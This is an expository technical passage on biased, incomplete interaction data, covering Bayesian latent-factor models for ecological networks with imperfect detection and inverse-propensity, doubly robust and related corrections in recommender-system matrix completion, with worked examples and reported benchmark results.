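average logit q(j) = ζ₀ + Σ ζₕ V(j,h)

Individual species vary around these averages, so two birds with the same factors can still have different detection scores.

The trait submodel predicts what ecologists can measure on the species itself. For trait m of bird i, it is

expected trait = βₘ₀ + Σ βₘₕ U(i,h)

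with a logit on the left-hand side when the trait is a yes-or-no matter. The data contained five bird traits, including body mass and the width of the open beak, and twelve plant traits, including fruit diameter and colour. Many values were missing, up to 80% for one plant trait, and the same submodel fills them in.

Sharing the factors makes sense because one characteristic can affect both eating and detection. Large birds, for example, are easier to see and can swallow larger fruit. The model therefore estimates a bird's factors from its traits, the plants it eats and how often ecologists record it, then uses them to predict whether it eats a plant it has never been recorded with. Some characteristics, such as a loud call, may affect only detection. The model can account for such a factor by giving it a large weight in the detection submodel and a weight near zero in the interaction submodel.

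### Relatives and surplus factors

Before seeing any data, the model expects closely related species to have similar factors. For each factor h, the values for all the birds come from a normal distribution with variance 1 and the correlation matrix

ρC + (1 − ρ)I

C contains the correlations implied by the birds' evolutionary tree, and I is the identity matrix, which represents unrelated species. The model estimates ρ, which lies between 0 and 1, separately for birds and plants. If the tree implies a correlation of 0.8 between two thrushes, their factors have a prior correlation of 0.4 when ρ is 0.5 and none when ρ is 0. In the Atlantic Forest data, the estimates were 0.97 for birds and 0.95 for plants, so the model relied heavily on information from related species, which is useful for a bird that few studies have covered.

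The right number of factors isn't known in advance, so the model starts with a generous number and uses a prior to shrink the weights of the extra ones. Each factor has a variance that controls the size of its weights in all three submodels. That variance is either allowed to be large or set to 0.01, which keeps the weights close to zero. With the settings used for the Atlantic Forest, the average prior probability that the variance is set to 0.01 is 17% for the first factor, 31% for the second and 42% for the third, and the last factor's variance is always set to 0.01. Each weight also has its own adjustment, so a factor can have a large effect on detection, for example, and very little on eating. In simulations, this prior did about as well as fixing the number of factors at six, and as well as or better than fixing it at three.

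### Fitting the model

The unknowns depend on one another, so no formula gives the answer directly. The researchers used Markov chain Monte Carlo, a method that produces a long series of plausible values for all the unknowns. The share of the series in which L(i,j) = 1 is the estimated probability that the bird would eat the fruit, known as the posterior probability. Each round of the algorithm does the following:

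1. It sets L to 1 for every recorded pair. For every other pair it draws L at random, using the formula for blank studies with the current values of π, p and q.
2. It updates the weights and latent factors, treating the current L as if it were known. A device called Pólya-Gamma augmentation adds temporary random variables that turn the awkward logit equations into ordinary normal distributions.
3. It proposes a small change to each detection score and to each ρ, then accepts or rejects the change according to how well the new value fits.
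4. It fills in the missing traits.

The researchers ran four such series of 80,000 rounds each and discarded the first half of each. A thousand rounds took 86 minutes on average, so a full series took nearly five days. In a separate timing test, the running time rose roughly in proportion to the number of species pairs. A thousand rounds took about two minutes with 50 birds and 50 plants, and more than an hour with 200 birds and 500 plants. The number of studies made little difference. With the larger set of species, a thousand rounds took 76 minutes for 10 studies and 73 minutes for 80.

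### Simulated forests with known answers

Nobody knows the true L for most pairs in a real forest, so Papadogeorgou and colleagues simulated data in which they did know it, keeping the numbers of species and studies from the real data. Their 24 scenarios varied in whether the same traits drove eating and detection, whether ecologists had measured all, some or none of the important traits, whether the traits were correlated, and how sparse the records were. In the sparse scenarios, 78% of the pairs could not have been recorded by any study, and the simulated studies found fewer than 5% of the possible interactions.

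Each model's score was the chance that, among pairs without a record, a pair with L = 1 got a higher predicted probability than a pair with L = 0. Guessing scores 50%. The full model matched or beat nearly every alternative in all 24 scenarios. This included scenarios in which different traits drove eating and detection, so sharing the factors did little harm even there.

Versions that ignored the bias, by treating every unrecorded pair as an impossible interaction, did very badly in every scenario. They also did worse on pairs that more studies could have recorded, even though those pairs have the most evidence. Such a model cannot distinguish a pair that ten suitable studies failed to record from a pair that no study could have recorded. The full model did better on the well-studied pairs.

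A variant of the model estimated the latent factors from the traits alone, so the patchy interaction records could not influence them. This variant always did worse than the full model in the scenarios with richer data. In the sparse scenarios, it sometimes did better on pairs that many studies could have recorded, which suggests that very sparse records can make the factor estimates less accurate.

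The simulated records followed the model's own detection rule, which gives each species one score. The tests therefore show that the correction works when that rule is right, but not how much accuracy it loses when the rule is wrong, for instance when detection depends on the particular pair of species.

### Predictions for the Atlantic Forest

For the real data, the researchers fitted the model with 100 recorded interactions treated as unobserved, then compared the predicted probabilities of those interactions with those of all pairs. They repeated this 30 times with different interactions. A model that predicted no better than chance would score 1 on the ratios below.

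| Version of the model | Hidden pairs ÷ all pairs (mean) | Hidden pairs ÷ all pairs (median) |
|---|---|---|
| Full model | 1.85 | 3.19 |
| Without bird body mass | 1.86 | 3.17 |
| Without fruit diameter | 1.84 | 3.06 |
| Genus and family instead of the evolutionary tree | 1.79 | 2.71 |
| No information about relatedness | 1.45 | 1.66 |
| Traits used directly, with no latent factors | 1.21 | 1.36 |

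Relatedness mattered most. Removing it cut the median ratio by nearly half, while removing either of the two most important continuous traits barely changed the ratio. Removing a trait may have had little effect partly because the remaining data can make up for it. For example, fruit length stayed in the data when fruit diameter was removed, and the two are strongly correlated.

The full model estimated a probability above 80% of an unrecorded interaction for about 5% of pairs, and a probability below 10% for 41%. The version that used traits directly put 18% of pairs above 80% and only 9% below 10%. It predicted that some species ate, or were eaten by, almost everything and others almost nothing, which the researchers considered unrealistic. Both versions corrected for focus, co-occurrence and detection, so the correction alone does not guarantee sensible predictions.

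### When most studies follow a single animal

The rule for a record requires the value of O for every species and study, but field reports rarely list every species in the area. For the Atlantic Forest, Papadogeorgou and colleagues counted a species as present only if the study had recorded it in some interaction. They regarded this as the cautious choice. Marking an absent plant as present would turn an uninformative missing record into evidence that birds do not eat its fruit.

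Counting unrecorded plants as absent distorts a model more when the study follows only one animal. Kampe, DeSisto and Dunson (2025), in *Covariate informed link prediction with extreme taxonomic bias*, give the example of a 1993 study of forest elephants in Cameroon's Santchou Reserve, which recorded only the plants that elephants ate. If all other plants count as absent, the data contain no case in which an elephant met a fruit and left it alone, and the model predicts that elephants eat whatever they come across. Elephants eat a wide range of plants, but they avoid some fruits, such as citrus. A study that followed two monkey species would be more informative. If one monkey ate a fruit and the other did not, the plant was certainly there, so the missing record for the second monkey would be some evidence that it avoids the fruit.

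For the African data, Kampe and colleagues used 268 sources on 267 fruit-eating animals and 958 plants. Of these sources, 82% centred on animals, and two thirds of those followed a single species. Only 1% tried to record a whole network. Together, the sources recorded 5,938 different animal-plant pairs, or 2.3% of all possible pairs.

Their extension treats the presence of an unrecorded species as another unknown. The user supplies a starting probability for each species and study. The expert version sets it at 75% if another study recorded the species at the same site, 50% if the nearest record comes from elsewhere in the same country, 25% if it comes from the same broad region of Africa, and 0% otherwise. The algorithm draws O at random in each round, as it does L. The estimated probability that a species was present falls if it had many suitable partners in the area and the study recorded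 it with none of them.

A blank now has three possible explanations: the plant was absent, the animal refused it, or the researchers missed the event. The less likely the plant is assumed to have been present, the less a blank counts against the interaction. Suppose an animal has an even chance of eating a certain fruit, and a study has a 40% chance of recording the interaction if the plant is present and the animal eats it. The probabilities that the animal eats the fruit, given one blank and given ten, are as follows.

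| Assumed chance that the plant was present | After one blank study | After ten blank studies |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50% | 50% |
| 25% | 47% | 26% |
| 75% | 41% | 3% |

The same ten blanks are worth nothing under the first assumption and close to a refutation under the third.

### Why recall misleads

Kampe and colleagues compared versions of the model by hiding 100 known interactions in each of ten trials. One measure was recall, the share of hidden interactions to which the model gives a probability above 50%. A model that predicts that every animal eats everything has perfect recall. Counting false alarms would normally expose this problem, but they can't be counted in presence-only data, which contain no confirmed refusals.

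Pseudo-precision gets around the problem by using all pairs as the standard of comparison:

pseudo-precision = average probability for hidden known interactions / average probability for all pairs

Pseudo-precision is the ratio of means that Papadogeorgou and colleagues had reported. A model that predicts that every pair interacts scores 1. A perfect model gives every real interaction a probability of 1 and every other pair 0, so its average probability over all pairs equals the prevalence, the true share of pairs that interact. Its pseudo-precision is therefore 1 divided by the prevalence, or 10 if one pair in ten interacts.

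Scores above that ceiling are a bad sign. The three invented models below make predictions for 1,000 pairs, of which 50 actually interact, so the ceiling is 20.

| Invented model | Probability for the 50 real interactions | Probability for the other 950 pairs | Recall | Pseudo-precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicts everything | 0.90 | 0.90 | 100% | 1.0 |
| Discriminates well | 0.80 | 0.05 | 100% | 9.1 |
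| Predicts almost nothing | 0.40 | 0.001 | 0% | 19.1 |

The last model ranks the pairs perfectly and scores close to the maximum, yet it gives no real interaction a high probability. Neither measure is reliable on its own, and interpreting pseudo-precision also requires some idea of the true prevalence.

The African results show the same pattern. In the table below, "likely" means a predicted probability above 75%, and the last column gives the total of recorded and likely interactions.

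| Treatment of species that a study did not record | Recall | Pseudo-precision | New likely interactions | Share of all pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absent | about 90% | 1.88 | 65,085 | 27.7% |
| Expert probabilities, held fixed | about 75% | 6.61 | 7,609 | 5.3% |
| Expert probabilities, adjusted by the model | about 75% | 7.62 | 5,255 | 4.4% |
| 75% everywhere, adjusted by the model | 66% | 12.56 | 1,434 | 2.9% |

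Treating unrecorded species as absent gives the highest recall, but its pseudo-precision shows that it does so by raising the probabilities of pairs in general. The researchers considered the resulting prevalence of 27.7% implausible because wild animals tend to have specialised diets. The full extension, in the third row, has lower recall but separates known interactions from the rest far better.

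The last row is harder to judge. Kampe and colleagues found its pseudo-precision of 12.56 suspiciously high, reasoning that an animal would probably eat at least 10% of the fruits available to it, which puts the ceiling at about 10. But the 10% is a rough guess, and if the true prevalence were 5%, the ceiling would be 20 and 12.56 would be unremarkable. A stronger argument against this version is that it gives plants a 74% chance of being present in studies from regions of Africa where the data contain no record of them. The researchers still recommend it as a default for users who know nothing about where species live, because it does much better than assuming absence.

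The versions predict between 1,434 and 65,085 new likely interactions, a 45-fold range, even though they all use the same field records. Fitting the model to the data barely changed the assumed probabilities of presence. In the expert version, starting values of 25%, 50% and 75% became fitted averages of 24%, 48% and 72% for animals. Only the starting value of 0% moved noticeably, to 8%, and only in the version that could adjust it. Kampe and colleagues describe these starting probabilities as strongly influential and advise choosing them with care. The extension replaces a bad assumption with a better one, but its predictions still depend on that assumption.

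The African scores do not show an improvement over the 1.85 from the Atlantic Forest, because the ceiling depends on prevalence, which may differ between the two networks, and because the tests were different. Kampe and colleagues removed a hidden pair from the focus of every study, so its blanks carried no information. Papadogeorgou and colleagues describe deleting only the records, which would leave some studies looking as if they had searched for the interaction and failed to find it. That makes a hidden interaction harder to recover.

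Both tests are also limited to interactions that somebody has recorded, which favour conspicuous species in well-studied places. A model could reliably recover the hidden ones and still do poorly on interactions that nobody has recorded, which are the ones it is meant to find.

### When records can be wrong or come as counts

The models so far treat one record as proof. For pollination this is a poor assumption, because insects sometimes land on flowers they do not usually pollinate and observers confuse similar species. Some models therefore work with the number of visits that ecologists counted. They assume that visits follow a Poisson distribution, the usual one for counts of independent events, with an average of

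average visits = C × σ(i) × τ(j) × (1 + r × B(i,j))

C is the sampling effort, σ(i) and τ(j) are the abundances of plant i and insect j, and B(i,j) is 1 if the insect prefers the plant and 0 otherwise. A preference multiplies the expected number of visits by 1 + r. If r is 9, a pair that would average half a visit without a preference averages five with a preference. Observing no visits then favours "no preference" by 90 to 1, and observing five favours a preference by about 1,100 to 1. Two visits are almost equally likely either way, so the inference for such a pair depends on data from the rest of the network.

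In this kind of model, σ and τ also depend on how easy a species is to see. A rare insect and a common one that observers overlook can produce the same counts, so the estimates don't reliably measure true abundance. Researchers can more easily check the model's fit by generating artificial counts from the fitted model and comparing them with the real ones. A poor match shows that some assumption is wrong.

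*Sparse Network Inference under Imperfect Detection and its Application to Ecological Networks* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) combines counts with latent factors. The true number of interactions between species i in one group and species j in another is Poisson with average λ(i,j), which is a sum of products of non-negative factors. Observers detect each interaction with probability P(i,j), so the recorded count is also Poisson, with average P(i,j) × λ(i,j). The detection probability depends on known features, such as the pitch and length of the call in recordings of animal sounds. The model assumes that most pairs of species do not interact, so it includes a penalty that pushes weak links towards zero. The penalty applies to similarities among species as well as to interactions between the two groups.

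The recorded counts determine only the product of the number of interactions and the probability of detecting each one. Ten interactions detected 20% of the time and four detected 50% of the time both give an average count of two. Zhang and colleagues therefore state that the data do not determine the overall scale of either quantity, and they score their estimates only after adjusting for scale. If each pair could have any detection probability, the data generally could not determine even the pattern of similarities among species. Modeling detection as a function of a few measured features, with the same coefficients for all pairs, can make that pattern recoverable under further conditions.

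On simulated 30-by-30 networks, the new method estimated detection more accurately than competing methods when 5% or 20% of the entries were missing. On three real datasets, covering hosts and parasites, plants and pollinators, and animal sounds at different locations, it predicted hidden links about as well as methods with no detection model. On the pollinator data, for example, both the new method and a plain factor model had a 73% chance of ranking a pair with a recorded interaction above a pair without one.

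This is less discouraging than it sounds, because the test could hardly have come out differently. The hidden entries were recorded counts, which imperfect detection had already reduced. A model that predicts the product of interaction and detection well will score well, even if it separates the two incorrectly. The same applies to any dataset whose hidden values were filtered in the same way as the visible ones.

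### Checking predictions in the field

The tests on the Atlantic Forest and African data measured only how well the models recovered interactions already on record. The 5,255 new interactions predicted from the African data are therefore hypotheses about where to look, and Zhang and colleagues list validation against independent observations as future work.

A useful field test would include species pairs with low and middling predicted probabilities of interaction as well as high ones. If ecologists checked only pairs above 75% and confirmed most of them, they would still not know how many interactions the model had missed. With pairs from the whole range, they could check whether roughly 80% of the pairs with an 80% prediction do interact. They would also need some pairs from poorly studied regions, where the predictions depend most on data from related species and assumptions about which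 species are present.

When such a test finds no interaction, the result is ambiguous in the same way as a blank in the original data. If both species are known to be present and each survey has a 20% chance of detecting a real interaction, it takes 14 blank surveys to bring the chance of having missed it below 5%. If each survey has only a 5% chance, it takes 59. The interactions that are hardest to detect, and so most likely to be missing from the records, also need the most surveys to check.

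## Completing a rating matrix with estimated observation probabilities

Music services and online shops, like ecologists, work with tables that have many missing entries. In a recommender system, the table has a row for each user and a column for each item, and users mostly rate items they expected to like. Ecologists can't make a randomly chosen bird consider a randomly chosen fruit, but these companies can ask people to rate randomly chosen songs or coats and compare the ratings with a model's predictions.

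The standard correction is inverse propensity weighting, which gives more weight to ratings that were unlikely to be recorded. Its best-known experiments date from 2016 to 2024. Papers from 2025 and 2026 have added theory and warnings about when the correction fails.

### Giving unlikely ratings more weight

Let e(u,i) be something the developer wants to average over the whole table, such as the rating that user u would give item i, or the squared error of a model's prediction of it. O(u,i) is 1 if the rating is in the log and 0 if it isn't, and P(u,i) is the chance that it is 1. For a table with N cells, the target and its weighted estimate are

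target = (1/N) Σ e(u,i)

estimate = (1/N) Σ O(u,i) × e(u,i) / P(u,i)

Both sums run over every cell, but empty cells add nothing to the estimate because O is 0. The average value of O(u,i) is P(u,i), so each term of the estimate averages P × e / P = e. The estimate is therefore unbiased, even if the ratings and the probabilities are closely related. It also doesn't matter whether observing one rating makes observing another more likely, because the average of a sum is the sum of the averages. But every probability must be correct, and it must be above zero because no weight can restore a rating that could never enter the log.

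In the earlier example of 1,000 readers, approving readers react 5% of the time and disapproving readers 20% of the time, so each of the 30 thumbs up gets a weight of 20 and each of the 80 thumbs down a weight of five. The weighted totals are 600 and 400, which match the numbers of readers who approved and disapproved.

Schnabel, Swaminathan and colleagues (2016), in *Recommendations as Treatments*, used the same weights to train a latent factor model. The model predicts each rating from the products of the user's and item's factors, plus a constant for each user, each item and the whole table. Training minimises

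Σ (rating − prediction)² / P(u,i) + a penalty on large factors

where the sum runs over recorded ratings. Setting every P to the same value gives ordinary matrix factorisation. When selection depends on the rating itself, even a correct model learns the wrong averages without weights.

Selection can also mislead a developer about which model is better. Schnabel and colleagues used a factor model to fill in every cell of a table of 944 users and 1,683 films, then revealed about 5% of the ratings. A one-star rating was 1/64 as likely to be revealed as a four-star or five-star one. They compared two sets of predictions that were correct except that the first predicted five stars for some one-star ratings and the second predicted five stars for some four-star ratings. The true average errors were 0.102 stars for the first set and 0.026 for the second. Averaging over only the revealed ratings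 gave 0.011 and 0.173, which made the first set look better. Weighting each revealed rating by the inverse of its known chance of being revealed gave 0.102 and 0.026, matching the true errors.

### Small chances make the estimate unstable

An estimate that is right on average can still be far off in a particular log. If ratings enter the log independently, each cell adds e² × (1 − P) / P to the variance of the sum, and this term grows without limit as P approaches zero. The table below shows the effect on the estimated number of approving readers when the true number is 600.

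| Chance that an approving reader reacts | Expected thumbs up | Readers each one stands for | Standard deviation of the estimate | Chance of no thumbs up at all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 30 | 20 | 107 | nearly zero |
| 0.5% | 3 | 200 | 346 | 5% |
| 0.05% | 0.3 | 2,000 | 1,095 | 74% |

In the last row, the estimate is zero for about three logs in four and 2,000 or more for the rest. The estimates average 600, but a developer with only one log would get an estimate far from that average.

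*Clipping* raises every chance below some floor to that floor, which limits how many readers one rating can stand for. With a floor of 0.5%, each thumbs up in the last row stands for 200 readers instead of 2,000. The standard deviation falls to 110, but the average estimate also falls, to 60. The typical error, which combines spread and bias, is 551, about half what it was. Clipping helps only when data are scarce. With a hundred times as many readers, the unclipped estimate would have a standard deviation of about 18% of the true value, while the clipped estimate would still be 90% too low on average.

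*Self-normalisation* divides the weighted total by the sum of the weights instead of by the number of cells. Suppose that by luck the log contains 36 thumbs up instead of 30. The plain estimates are then 720 approving readers and 400 disapproving ones, or 112% of the people who read the response. Dividing 720 by 1,120 gives 64% approval, which is closer to the true 60% than the plain estimate of 72%. Self-normalisation introduces a small bias but often reduces the variance. Only the ratio between the observation probabilities then matters. With 30 thumbs up, a developer who believed the reaction rates were 2.5% and 10% would estimate 1,200 approving readers and 800 disapproving ones, which is still 60% approval. Self-normalisation is useful for evaluation, but Schnabel and colleagues point out that it doesn't change which model fits best, because every candidate's error is divided by the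 same number.

An error in the ratio changes the estimated approval rate. If the developer assumes that disapproving readers react 10% of the time when the true figure is 20%, the 80 thumbs down count as 800 readers and the estimate is 43%. An error in the assumed chance multiplies a cell's contribution, on average, by the true chance divided by the assumed one.

### Where the chances come from

A company that chooses at random which advertisement to show knows the probability of showing each one because it set those probabilities. When users choose what to rate, the probability of observing each rating is unknown, and Schnabel and colleagues used two methods to estimate it.

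The first needs a small sample of ratings for randomly assigned items. If the chance of recording depends only on the rating, Bayes' rule gives

P(recorded | rating r) = P(rating r | recorded) × P(recorded) / P(rating r)

The log supplies every term on the right-hand side except the last, which comes from the random sample. In the 1,000-reader example, 27.3% of reactions are thumbs up, 11% of readers react, and 60% approve in a survey, so the chance that an approving reader reacts is 0.273 × 0.11 / 0.60, or 5%. For this one response, the survey alone would have answered the question, but the method is more useful when the survey covers many items with too few ratings to judge each one separately. The developer then applies the same set of chances to the whole log, assuming that satisfied users are equally likely to rate every item.

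The second method, logistic regression, needs no survey. It uses known features of the user and item, plus an adjustment for each user and each item, to predict whether a cell is filled. It assumes that once these are taken into account, the rating doesn't affect its chance of being recorded. Data that meet this assumption are called missing at random.

Systems that learn from clicks often use an even simpler formula for observation probabilities, based on an item's popularity. *Accurate and Diverse Recommendations via Propensity-Weighted Linear Autoencoders* (2025) describes setting these probabilities appropriately as a remaining major challenge.

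### Modelling ratings and missingness together

Weighting handles the two problems separately, first estimating the chances and then fitting the ratings. The older joint-likelihood approach fits both at once, and it is the closest relative of the ecological models. Marlin, Zemel and colleagues (2007), in *Collaborative Filtering and the Missing at Random Assumption*, set it out by imagining that users first form an opinion of every item, and that a second process then hides most of those opinions:

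P(ratings and blanks) = P(ratings) × P(blanks | ratings)

The first factor is the data model and the second is the missing-data model. Since nobody sees the hidden ratings, the likelihood of a blank cell adds up the possibilities:

P(blank) = Σ P(rating r) × (1 − P(recorded | rating r))

where the sum runs over the possible ratings. If the chance of recording were the same for every rating, the second factor would be a constant, the probabilities of the ratings would add up to 1, and the blank would say nothing about the user's tastes. Ordinary matrix factorisation relies on this and drops the blanks. If the chance differs between ratings, each blank is evidence. Of the 890 readers who didn't react in the example, 570 approved and 320 didn't, so a silent reader has a 64% chance of having approved, slightly above the 60% for readers in general. Ecologists use blank studies in the same way,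 except that their blanks count against an interaction.

Hernández-Lobato, Houlsby and Ghahramani (2014), in *Probabilistic Matrix Factorization with Non-random Missing Data*, built a joint model of star ratings and which ratings are missing, using a latent factor model for the ratings. They described it as the first practical model of its kind. A joint model can use everything in the table, but a mistake in either part can distort the other. For example, a wrong missing-data model can change what the blanks imply about people's tastes. With weighting, a developer can replace the model of the observation probabilities without rebuilding the model of the ratings.

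### Tests on randomly assigned songs and coats

Schnabel and colleagues compared these approaches on two datasets whose test ratings were for randomly assigned items. In the Yahoo data, 15,400 users gave over 300,000 training ratings to songs they had chosen, and 5,400 of them also rated ten random songs each. For the Coat data, 290 Amazon Mechanical Turk workers searched an online shop of 300 coats for the one they most wanted to buy. Each then rated 24 of the coats they had looked at and 16 random ones. The figures are mean squared errors (lower is better) on the random ratings, which run from one to five.

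| Method | Yahoo | Coat |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted matrix factorisation | 0.989 | 1.093 |
| Unweighted matrix factorisation | 1.891 | 1.202 |
| Joint model of Hernández-Lobato and colleagues | 2.175 | 1.214 |
| Their model, assuming ratings are missing at random | 2.166 | 1.220 |

Weighting cut the error by 48% on Yahoo and 9% on Coat. The joint model did worse than unweighted factorisation on both, and it scored nearly the same without the half that models missing data. Schnabel and colleagues suggest that weighting did better because it needs no assumptions about how ratings arise.

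The Yahoo result is less impressive than it looks, for two reasons. The weighted method used 5% of the random ratings, about 2,700, to estimate the observation probabilities, and the paper doesn't describe giving them to the joint model. More importantly, predicting the same rating for every user and song would have achieved most of the gain. *Going Beyond Popularity and Positivity Bias* (Huang, Oosterhuis and colleagues, 2024) reports that 51% of Yahoo ratings are one star, 25% two, 15% three, 6% four and 3% five. If the random ratings follow that distribution, always predicting 1.83 stars would give a mean squared error of about 1.11. Unweighted factorisation does far worse than this because it learned from songs that people had chosen, and so predicts high ratings everywhere. Weighting mostly lowers the average prediction to the right level, and only the final reduction in error of about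 a tenth, from 1.11 to 0.99, reflects knowledge of who likes what.

An earlier joint model by Marlin and Zemel had reached 1.115 on the same data, so joint modelling can at least get the average right. The model's mean absolute error was 0.770, slightly lower than the 0.810 for weighting. The comparison is therefore stronger evidence against one joint model than against joint modelling in general.

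A correction could halve the squared error on Yahoo without changing the order of any two songs, and such a correction would not help a reward model. The published error figures do not measure how much the order improved.

Schnabel and colleagues also tested weighting with poor estimates of the observation probabilities. In simulations, they estimated the probabilities from smaller and smaller random samples, and weighting still beat no weighting. However, the simulated probabilities depended only on the star rating, as the estimation method assumed, so the simulations didn't test how well weighting works when that assumption is wrong.

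### When the item and the rating both matter

Popular songs get more ratings than obscure ones, and songs people love get more ratings than songs they dislike. Huang and colleagues let the probability of observing a rating depend on both the item and the rating's value. They estimated this probability with the Bayes' rule method, but counted each combination of item and star rating separately.

Estimating an observation probability for each combination of song and star rating requires much more data. The 1,000 Yahoo songs and five possible ratings make 5,000 combinations, and the 2,700 random ratings set aside for the estimates provide only about half a rating per combination. If no randomly assigned listener gave a song five stars, the formula divides by zero. The researchers therefore added between one and ten imaginary observations to each count, a technique called Laplace smoothing. They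 also alternated between training the user factors and the item factors, because the very uneven weights made training both at once unstable. Their mean squared errors were as follows.

| What the chance of recording depends on | Yahoo | Coat |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (no weighting) | 1.830 | 1.292 |
| The item | 1.943 | 1.228 |
| The rating | 0.989 | 1.173 |
| The item and the rating | 0.963 | 1.102 |

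Weighting by item alone made the Yahoo predictions worse than no weighting. Weighting by rating accounted for nearly all of the improvement on Yahoo, as expected if most of the problem was the average level. Part of the remaining gain came from the training method. When both versions used alternating training, weighting by both item and rating cut the error by 1.4% on Yahoo and 6% on Coat compared with weighting by rating alone.

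The choice of prediction model also mattered. A variational autoencoder, a kind of neural network, scored 1.139 on Coat without correction, better than factorisation weighted by rating. On Yahoo it scored 1.418, so a more flexible model wasn't a substitute for the correction there.

*Computational Efficient and Minimax Optimal Nonignorable Matrix Completion* (2025) develops theory for a still more general case, in which the probability that a rating is recorded can depend on the rating itself and on parameters that vary from cell to cell. However, the theory assumes that the ratings come from a low-rank matrix of underlying parameters, and that a higher parameter always makes high ratings more likely.

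### Doubly robust estimation

Another way to reduce variance is to guess the missing values and use weights only to correct the guesses. Suppose the developer wants a model's average prediction error, and a second model supplies a guess g(u,i) of the error in every cell. With P̂ for the assumed chance of recording, the doubly robust estimate is

(1/N) Σ [ g(u,i) + O(u,i) × (e(u,i) − g(u,i)) / P̂(u,i) ]

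Every cell contributes its guess, and each recorded cell adds a weighted correction for how wrong the guess was. On average, the estimate for one cell is off by

(e − g) × (P / P̂ − 1)

This is zero if either the guess or the assumed chance is right. In the invented cases below, the true error is 1.0 and the true chance of recording is 10%.

| Guessed error | Assumed chance | Guess alone | Weighting alone | Doubly robust |
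|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 10% | 0.8 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 1.0 | 5% | 1.0 | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| 0.8 | 5% | 0.8 | 2.0 | 1.2 |
| 0.4 | 2.5% | 0.4 | 4.0 | 2.8 |

The last row shows that when both inputs are bad, the answer can be worse than the guess alone. This happens whenever the assumed chance is less than half the true one. When the assumed chance is right, good guesses greatly reduce the variance. In the first row, the weighted part has an error of 0.2 instead of 1.0, which cuts the standard deviation to a fifth.

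Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2019) trained the rating model and the imputation model together in *Doubly Robust Joint Learning for Recommendation on Data Missing Not at Random*. Their method outperformed earlier ones on four real datasets. *Enhanced Doubly Robust Learning for Debiasing Post-Click Conversion Rate Estimation* (2021) derived the estimator's bias and variance and used them to design a version with lower variance. *StableDR* (2022) showed that extremely small observation probabilities can make the bias and variance unbounded, and proposed a more stable version.

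The doubly robust method offers little protection if the rating itself affects who responds. *Addressing Correlated Latent Exogenous Variables in Debiased Recommender Systems* (2025) defines the chance that a rating is recorded as a function of observed user and item features, with no term for the rating. Suppose the 1,000 readers in the example have identical features. The estimated chance is 11% for all of them, and a guessing model trained on the log predicts 27% approval. Both are wrong, and the doubly robust estimate of approval is 27%, the same as in the uncorrected log.

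Unrecorded influences on both ratings and responses cause the same problem. *PUID* (2026) notes that they make the estimated chances wrong, and describes methods that limit the error. The developer assumes that the true weight lies within some range of the estimated one and trains the model against the worst case in that range. If each reader's weight could be anywhere from half to double the estimate, approval in the example could be anywhere from 9% to 60%. The true figure is only just inside that range, and the developer can't determine from the log how wide the range of weights should be.

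### Estimating the chances from the pattern of blanks

For any rating matrix with missing entries, we can build a second, complete matrix that marks which ratings are present. Ma and Chen (2019), in *Missing Not at Random in Matrix Completion*, estimated the probability of observing each rating from this second matrix alone, without a survey or any information about users and items. They noticed that missing ratings come in blocks. For example, a vegan rates no steakhouses, and someone who never visits London rates no London restaurants. A few types of user and item may therefore explain most of the pattern.

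Their method treats each filled or empty cell as the result of a biased coin toss:

P(u,i) = σ(A(u,i))

where σ is the sigmoid function that appears in the Bradley-Terry model. It looks for the table A that makes the actual pattern most probable, subject to limits on the size of its entries and on its nuclear norm, a measure that is small for tables built from a few latent factors. The estimated chances then supply the weights for completing the table of ratings. Like the ecological models, the method uses latent structure to explain both the ratings and their absence. But it estimates the two structures separately, and the ratings have no influence on the estimated chances.

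Ma and Chen proved that the estimates converge on the true chances as the table grows. For m users and n items, the mean squared error of the chances is, with high probability, at most

4eτ(1/√m + 1/√n)

where e is about 2.718 and τ is the limit on the nuclear norm, adjusted for the size of the table. The guarantee is weak for tables of realistic size. With τ equal to 1 and 10,000 users and items, the bound is 0.22, while guessing 50% for every cell can never give an error above 0.25. The method did much better than its guarantee in simulations with 200 users and 300 items, with mean squared errors of 0.05 and 0.01 on two datasets.

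The gains on real ratings were small and inconsistent. Ma and Chen weighted six existing completion methods and tested them on the random Coat ratings, with these mean squared errors:

| Completion method | No weights | Weights from the pattern of blanks | Weights from logistic regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| PMF | 1.000 | 0.999 | 1.025 |
| SVD | 1.203 | 1.202 | 1.234 |
| SVD++ | 1.208 | 1.248 | 1.418 |
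| SoftImpute | 1.064 | 0.998 | 1.069 |
| MaxNorm | 1.168 | 1.471 | 1.537 |
| WTN | 1.396 | 1.396 | 1.340 |

Weights estimated from which ratings were missing clearly improved one of the six methods and worsened another, but changed most of the others very little. Weights from logistic regression made five of the six methods worse, although Schnabel and colleagues had found that such weights reduced the error on the same dataset, Coat. Unweighted PMF, a standard factor model, had a lower error than their weighted result of 1.093. Minor differences mean little because the studies tuned their models differently and Coat is small. Still, choosing a different completion method changed the error more than weighting usually did.

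Weighting looked better on MovieLens, a set of 100,000 film ratings, where it cut PMF's error from 0.896 to 0.845. But the test ratings were also for films that users had chosen, so, like the hidden pollinator counts, they can't show whether the correction works for films that users hadn't chosen.

The approach also has a more basic limit. The pattern of blanks can show that a certain type of user rarely rates a certain type of item, but not that a user reacts only on days when an answer is unusually annoying, because that depends on the individual rating and leaves no block of blanks in the table. Ma and Chen's model assumes that, given the observation probabilities, whether a rating is recorded doesn't depend on such day-to-day variation. Their theory also assumes that cells are filled independently of one another and that every cell has a nonzero probability of being filled.

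### Ratings that could never have entered the log

Some observation probabilities may be zero. If a person only watches horror films, the weight for that person's rating of a romance would be one divided by zero. *Causal Matrix Completion* (Agarwal, Dahleh and colleagues, 2021) avoids this problem by not estimating probabilities. Its method, synthetic nearest neighbours, fills an empty cell by finding other users who rated that item and also rated several items that the target user rated. It then combines those users' ratings to approximate the target user's.

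In this invented example, Eva and Finn have rated three films out of ten, and Dan has rated two.

| | Horror film | Comedy | Romance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eva | 8 | 4 | 10 |
| Finn | 4 | 8 | 2 |
| Dan | 7 | 5 | ? |

Three quarters of Eva's ratings plus one quarter of Finn's gives 7 for the horror film and 5 for the comedy, which exactly matches Dan's ratings. The same mixture gives 8 for the romance. The calculation doesn't use the chance that Dan would rate a romance, so it works even if that chance is zero.

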